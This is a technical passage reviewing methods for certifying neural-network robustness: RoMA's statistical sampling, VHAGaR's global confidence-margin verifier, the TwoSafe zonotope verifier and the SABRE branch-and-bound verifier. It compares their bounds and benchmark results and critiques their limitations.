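RoMA assumes that the wrong-label scores around a single image are normally distributed. The scores passed a normality test for only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the rest, RoMA applies a Box–Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale, and tests again. If the second test fails, RoMA returns no result, which happened for 18% of queries in one experiment and about 10% in another. An average over the remaining images may be biased, because they may be more or less robust than those left out. Passing the test is also weak evidence about the far tail, where rare adversarial examples lie, because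 1,000 samples usually contain no event with a probability of one in a million.

RoMA's estimates can nevertheless be accurate for common failures. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) found that they differed from the exact probabilities by less than one percentage point for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Baluta and colleagues avoid the assumption of normality by counting failures directly, but their simplest version needs more than 55 million samples to decide whether a failure rate is above 10%, with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence. Their tool PROVERO reduces this number by adapting its tests as it runs.

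### A proposed certificate for regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl proposed RoMA and gRoMA as a basis for certifying high-risk AI systems. A public authority would set a maximum acceptable failure probability and the range of perturbations. The developer would calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system would pass if the bound did not exceed that maximum. The test needs no access to the network's internals, and another body could repeat it. Levy and Perl suggest that it could provide evidence of robustness under the EU AI Act and serve the "Measure" function of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

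Setting the limit publicly before testing is a sensible safeguard against looking at the results repeatedly and choosing a convenient threshold. The paper's example applies the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour to an automatic emergency braking system, but reports no measurements. The method cannot realistically verify a limit that low. If the limit applied to each random perturbation, Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 10¹⁸ images for 99% confidence. Even the simpler formula for a sample with no failures would require 4.6 billion independent draws. Converting a probability per image into a rate per hour would also require knowing how often each condition occurs on the road.

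Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. They also accept that the certificate no longer holds if driving conditions move outside the tested range, and that it does not apply to malicious attacks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers cybersecurity as well as accuracy and robustness, so a developer would need separate evidence, from attacks or verifiers, that nobody can deliberately cause the failures that random noise rarely produces.

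## VHAGaR: a worst case over every possible input

Sampling can bound the share of weak inputs in a population, but it can't guarantee that any particular input is robust. VHAGaR, a verifier that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen introduced in 2024, computes a confidence threshold above which every possible input is guaranteed to be robust. Without a threshold, no useful network would pass, because a perturbation can change the classification of inputs next to the network's decision boundaries.

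### The lowest safe confidence

For a class c, VHAGaR measures confidence by the smallest margin over any rival class:

margin(x) = score_c(x) − max { score_k(x) : k ≠ c }

The network labels x as c when this margin is positive. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call it the class confidence. The user first chooses which changes to permit, such as L∞ changes of up to 0.05 or the blackening of a particular square. The network is then δ-globally robust for class c if, for every input x and every permitted altered version x′,

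margin(x) ≥ δ implies label(x′) = c.

The measure of robustness is the smallest δ for which this holds. A low value is good, because the guarantee then covers more inputs.

In an invented example, a classifier has a single input x between 0 and 1. Its score for class A is 10x and its score for class B is always 6, so the margin for A is 10x − 6 and the label is A when x is above 0.6. The permitted change moves x by up to 0.1. An input at 0.65 has a margin of 0.5, and moving it to 0.55 changes its label. An input at 0.7 has a margin of 1 and can be moved exactly to the boundary at 0.6, which the definition counts as a failure. Every input above 0.7 keeps its label, so the lowest safe margin for class A is just above 1 (strictly, the next number the computer can represent).

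VHAGaR takes a set of changes and looks for the confidence margin above which none of them alters a label, whereas DeepTRE and FocusBranch take an image and look for the distance to the nearest change that alters its label. For those two, attacks give upper bounds and proofs give lower bounds, but for VHAGaR it is the reverse. The attack on the input at 0.65 gives a lower bound because it shows that the lowest safe margin is above 0.5. A proof that no input with a margin of 2 or more can lose its label would give an upper bound of 2.

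Margins from different networks are not directly comparable, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing any label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore also report δ as a percentage of the highest margin that any input can reach. In the example, the highest margin is 4, at x = 1, so the lowest safe margin is 25% of it.

A user can also check robustness against one particular wrong label, since mistaking an altered dog for a cat may be tolerable when mistaking it for a truck is not. On an MNIST network with 550 neurons, blackening a 5 × 5 square near the centre can turn a 5 into a 4 only at margins of up to about 2. It can turn a 5 into a 0 at margins of up to about 13, so that mistake is possible even for 5s that the network classifies much more confidently.

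### Two copies of the network

A standard optimisation solver cannot directly handle a condition that must hold for all inputs. VHAGaR instead searches for the exception with the largest margin:

maximise margin(x), subject to label(x′) ≠ c for some permitted x′

Every input with a larger margin is safe, so the solution differs from the lowest safe margin only by the computer's numerical precision.

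VHAGaR writes this search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program contains two copies of the network, the first with input x and the second with input x′. Constraints link the two inputs, for example by keeping each pixel of x′ within 0.05 of the same pixel of x. The solver maximises δ, subject to the first copy giving class c a margin of at least δ and the second giving its highest score to a chosen wrong class. VHAGaR solves one such program for each wrong class and takes the largest result.

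Each ReLU unit needs a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output z must satisfy

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ v − l·(1 − a).

These constraints force z = v when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. The encoding is therefore exact, but the solver may have to try many combinations of zeros and ones. One copy of a network with 500 such units has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, and two copies have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

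### Dependencies that prune the search

Many of these combinations are impossible because the two inputs are so similar. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a network that takes 16 pixels as input and has four ReLU units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. The permitted change blackens one corner pixel.

Three of the four units in the first layer are not connected to that pixel, so they have the same values in both copies, and the solver needs three fewer 0-or-1 variables. The fourth unit has a positive weight on the pixel, so blackening the pixel can only lower the unit's output. If this unit is off in the first copy, it must be off in the second. In the next layer, one unit has a positive weight on the fourth unit, so its output can only fall, and the other has a negative weight on it, so its output can only rise.

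VHAGaR passes such equalities and inequalities from layer to layer. Where this rule is inconclusive, VHAGaR can solve a smaller optimisation problem to check whether a unit's value in one copy is always at least as large as in the other. Missing a dependency slows the computation, but the bounds remain valid.

### Attacks on unknown inputs

VHAGaR is not given an image to attack, so it has to search for the image as well as the change. It starts with up to 10,000 inputs, drawn from a dataset and from random noise, whose margins cover a wide range. It then adjusts the inputs and the changes together by gradient steps, trying to raise each input's margin while its altered version still gets the wrong label.

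In another small example, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen start with six inputs whose margins are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The attack lowers the margins that are too high for the change to succeed and raises the one that is too low, until all six equal 2, the true maximum. The starting inputs need a wide range of margins because nobody knows the maximum in advance, and inputs that start close to it converge faster.

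The largest margin found this way becomes the solver's first lower bound, so the solver can skip every combination that leads to a smaller margin. The attack also provides hints about where to start the search. If a ReLU unit is in the same state in more than 95% of the successful attacks, the solver starts from that state. A wrong hint may slow the solver down but cannot make a bound invalid.

### Stopping the solver early

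The commercial solver Gurobi updates both bounds as it runs. It raises the lower bound when it finds a higher-margin input whose label a permitted change can alter. It reduces the upper bound when it rules out such inputs above some margin. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen prove that the interval between the bounds always contains the lowest safe margin and that, with enough time, it shrinks to the computer's precision. On an MNIST network with 540 neurons and a change that blackens part of the image, the two bounds met after 72 seconds. With the two-copy encoding alone, they were still far apart after ten minutes.

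In six tests with a three-hour limit, the full method was on average 78.6 times faster than the encoding alone. This average is high mainly because of two tests in which the encoding alone ran out of time and the full method was at least 200 times faster. In the other four tests, it was two to five times faster. Most of the gain came from the dependencies, since adding the attack to them made the program only 1.7 times faster on average.

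### Results after three hours

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared VHAGaR with Marabou, a general-purpose verifier that can decide whether a network is robust for a given δ. They used binary search to turn Marabou's answers into bounds. With three hours for each pair of a class and a wrong label, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou.

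The gaps have no stated unit, but they look much more like raw scores than percentages. The highest margin an input can reach ranges from about 3 to 147 across networks, so the average gaps depend mostly on the networks with large scores. As a percentage of that maximum, VHAGaR's gap averages about 3 percentage points over the 50 tests in the main comparison and is at most 1 point in 37 of them. The widest gaps are on Fashion-MNIST, where the lower and upper bounds were 30% and 59% for L∞ changes of up to 0.05, and 17% and 52% for a brightness increase of up to 0.1.

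The results for the largest network, as percentages of the highest possible margin, include:

| Permitted change | VHAGaR | Marabou | Dataset sampling (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ change of up to 0.05 | 25 | 0 to 304 | 12 |
| Brightness increase of up to 0.25 | 21 to 23 | 1 to 373 | 8 |
| Blackening a 5 × 5 square near the centre | 18 to 19 | 0 to 307 | 5 |
| Blackening a 5 × 5 square in a corner | 2 | 1 to 303 | 0 |
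| Any change to a patch of up to 9 × 9 pixels near the centre | 61 | 1 to 303 | 14 |
| Rotation by 10° | 79 | 0 to 595 | 15 |
| Shift of one to three pixels in both directions | 99 | 0 to 302 | 25 |

Marabou's upper bounds are all above 100%. No input has a margin that high, so these bounds contain no information. Replacing them with 100% would cut Marabou's average gap by about two-thirds, but VHAGaR's gap would still be much smaller because Marabou's lower bounds on this network are close to zero.

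Three of the published comparisons, all for the 550-neuron MNIST network, are inconsistent. For changes to a patch of up to 3 × 3 pixels near the centre, for example, VHAGaR's upper bound is 13% but Marabou's lower bound is 24%. These figures are averages over pairs of classes, and either the two averages cover different pairs or at least one of the bounds is wrong.

The guarantees for small rotations and shifts are surprisingly weak. On the largest network, even a 1° rotation has a lowest safe margin of between 59% and 61% of the highest possible margin, while the most confident images in the dataset reach only 42%. The guarantees for rotations, shifts and the 9 × 9 patch therefore cover few dataset images, if any. The same is true of 19 of the 50 tests in the main comparison, where the average upper bound is above the highest margin in the dataset.

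These averages also describe attacks that each aim at one wrong label. Protecting against all nine wrong labels requires the largest of the nine bounds, which is at least as high as their average.

### Why sampling misses the worst input

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tested a simpler approach based on DeepTRE's idea of examining every image in a dataset. For each of 70,000 images, they checked whether a permitted change could alter the label, and they recorded the largest margin among the images where it could. This took a fraction of a minute in most tests, but VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times as high.

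Sampling can only give a lower bound, because an input outside the sample may have a larger margin and still fail. In the one-input example, a sample at 0.1, 0.3, 0.65 and 0.9 contains one class A input that fails, 0.65, which gives a lower bound of 0.5. The true value is 1, and a sample would have to include exactly 0.7 to find it. The statistical guarantees described earlier do not help, because they limit how common weak inputs are, not how confident the network can be about one of them.

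Sampling dataset images also systematically underestimates the maximum. On the 550-neuron MNIST network, no dataset image has a margin above 30% of the highest possible margin, so sampling cannot return more than that. For shifts of one to three pixels, it returned 19%, while the true value was about 93%. VHAGaR's attack avoids this limit by changing the inputs.

VHAGaR's lower bounds were 25.6 times as high as the values from a second baseline, which sampled 70,000 random inputs. This comparison is less informative because the baseline, following gRoMA, reported the average over its samples, which would be below the maximum even if they included the worst input.

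### When the worst input is noise

The input that determines VHAGaR's answer may be meaningless noise, so the earlier objection to checking every possible input applies here too. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that the set of all inputs includes every meaningful image, so the guarantee also holds for real images, though it may be stricter than necessary.

This reply works for the upper bound but not the lower one. If no input with a margin above 19% of the maximum can have its label changed, no real image with such a margin can either. But an attack on a noisy input with a margin of 18% does not show that any real image with that margin is vulnerable. A high δ is therefore weak evidence that a network will fail in practice.

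Combining the two methods bounds the worst case over meaningful images. Dataset sampling provides the lower bound, because its failures are real images, and VHAGaR provides the upper bound. For the 5 × 5 square near the centre in the table, the lowest safe margin for meaningful images lies between 5% and 19%. For shifts of one to three pixels, it lies between 25% and 99%, a range too wide to be very informative.

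### Confidence as a probability

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues presented TwoSafe, a verifier that measures confidence as a probability. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. As before, conf(x) is the probability of the predicted label. For a confidence threshold τ and a largest L∞ change ε, TwoSafe can check either of two properties for all inputs x and y at most ε apart:

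- asymmetric: if conf(x) > τ, then label(x) = label(y)
- symmetric: if conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ, then label(x) = label(y)

The asymmetric property resembles VHAGaR's. A probability above τ implies a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. So if VHAGaR proves for every class that inputs with a margin of 2.2 or more are safe, the asymmetric property holds at 90%. But a high probability doesn't guarantee robustness. With ten classes, a margin of 13 gives a probability of at least 99.998%, yet blackening the central square can make the 550-neuron network mistake a 5 with about that margin for a 0.

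The symmetric property is weaker. If a small change to an image moves the network's classification from dog with 95% confidence to cat with 60% confidence, it violates the asymmetric property at a threshold of 80%, but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues argue that such a change is acceptable if the system rejects uncertain predictions or passes them to a person. However, an attacker could force the system to reject an image that it would otherwise classify with confidence.

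### Differential halo zonotopes

TwoSafe follows a whole set of input pairs through the network at once, enclosing the possible values in zonotopes, rather than searching through the states of the ReLU units. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and moving along each of several directions by a factor between −1 and 1. Weighted sums turn one zonotope into another exactly. A ReLU unit that can be either on or off requires an approximation, which adds one direction.

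Bounding the two outputs separately and subtracting their ranges would give very loose bounds. In one example, two identical inputs go through the same ReLU unit, so the true difference is 0, but the separate approximations allow any difference from −1 to 1. TwoSafe therefore tracks the difference in a third zonotope, which gives 0 here.

The "halo" refers to how TwoSafe represents two inputs that are close but not equal. For a single number between 0 and 1 and a largest change of 0.1, it writes

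x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05t
y = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05t′

where s, t and t′ each lie between −1 and 1. The shared factor s moves both inputs together, and t and t′ move them separately. Their difference, 0.05(t − t′), is never more than 0.1. Athavale and colleagues prove that this form covers every permitted pair and no others.

At the output, TwoSafe checks for each pair of different labels whether the zonotopes allow x to receive one label and y the other with enough confidence. If they don't allow this for any pair of labels, the property holds. If the result is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the problem by halving the range of a factor such as s. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first half then covers inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the second covers inputs from 0.45 to 1, so both contain the input pair 0.48 and 0.52. Cutting the input range itself in half would lose this pair, because the two inputs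 fall in different halves.

Athavale and colleagues tested confidence thresholds from 60% to 99% with a limit of two hours. The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each property:

| Network | Largest change ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier, 80 ReLU units | 0.001 | 90% | 80% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 300 units | 0.001 | 70% | 60% |
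| Human activity recognition, 500 units | 0.001 | 60% | 60% |
| Human activity recognition, 500 units | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

The activity network classifies movements such as walking from 561 sensor values. It is the largest of the four networks tested, but each of its successful proofs took less than 13 seconds and needed no splitting. Training had pushed many of its weights towards zero, which tends to make verification easier. The proof for the aircraft network at 60% took almost two hours and 168,798 splits.

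For the activity network and a change of 0.01, TwoSafe also found a counterexample to the symmetric property at 60%. Together with the proof at 90%, this places the lowest safe threshold between 60% and 90%. Repeated runs at different thresholds could narrow the interval, much like VHAGaR's bounds. The counterexample also refutes the asymmetric property at 60%, which TwoSafe ran out of memory trying to check.

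A guarantee holds trivially if no input reaches the required confidence. Athavale and colleagues found inputs that reach it for every network except the aircraft one. Their tests of that network also cover only a small part of its input range. They describe their networks as an order of magnitude larger than those in earlier work, but they compare them only with the verifier limited to about 15 neurons. They do not compare them with VHAGaR, which had handled 2,077 neurons for a similar property two years earlier.

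### Limiting the change in scores

The verifier SABRE, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* introduced in August 2026, uses the older kind of definition that limits how far a score can move. For all inputs x and y in a chosen box and one chosen output of the network,

if no component of x and y differs by more than ε, then |score(x) − score(y)| ≤ δ.

Here δ is the largest permitted change in a score, whereas in VHAGaR it is the confidence an input needs before the guarantee applies. The rule here applies to all inputs in the box, however uncertain the network is about them. This suits a network whose output is a control action. The paper's example is adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should lead to similar actions.

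For a classifier, the rule guarantees that every input with a margin above 2δ keeps its label, because if no score can change by more than δ, no margin can change by more than 2δ. The converse does not hold, since scores can change a lot without changing the label.

SABRE also compares two copies of the network and tracks the difference between each pair of matching units. If the input of a ReLU unit is higher by D in the first copy than in the second, its output is higher by between 0 and D. Suppose D can be anything from −1 to 1. At D = 0, the true output difference is 0, but the straight-line bounds that SABRE starts from allow a difference of up to 0.5 in either direction. SABRE removes this error by treating D ≤ 0 and D ≥ 0 as separate cases.

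SABRE uses branch and bound, splitting on the sign of the difference between two matching units, whereas earlier methods split on whether a single unit is on or off. In the paper's small example, splitting on a single unit limits the output difference to between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference limits it to between −0.067 and 0.15. At each step, SABRE estimates which split would tighten the final bounds the most. The method is sound but not complete, because the signs of all the differences do not determine whether each unit is on or off.

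The tests covered 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. SABRE first runs RaVeN, an existing verifier that never splits, and starts splitting only if RaVeN fails:

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting on single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
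| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

The last column gives the better of two versions. RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%. On CIFAR-10, splitting on single units worked better overall, but the result depended on the size of the change. At ε = 1/256, SABRE added 5 problems and splitting on single units added 16. At ε = 3/256, SABRE added 8 and splitting on single units added 4. The paper attributes the weak results for small changes to the network's many ReLU units that can be either on or off, since each split then improves the bounds only slightly.

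SABRE's largest network has more than four times as many neurons as VHAGaR's, but each of SABRE's image tests only compares pairs of inputs within a small box around a single image, where no pixel differs from the original by more than 12/256. VHAGaR's results for its 2,077-neuron network cover all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.
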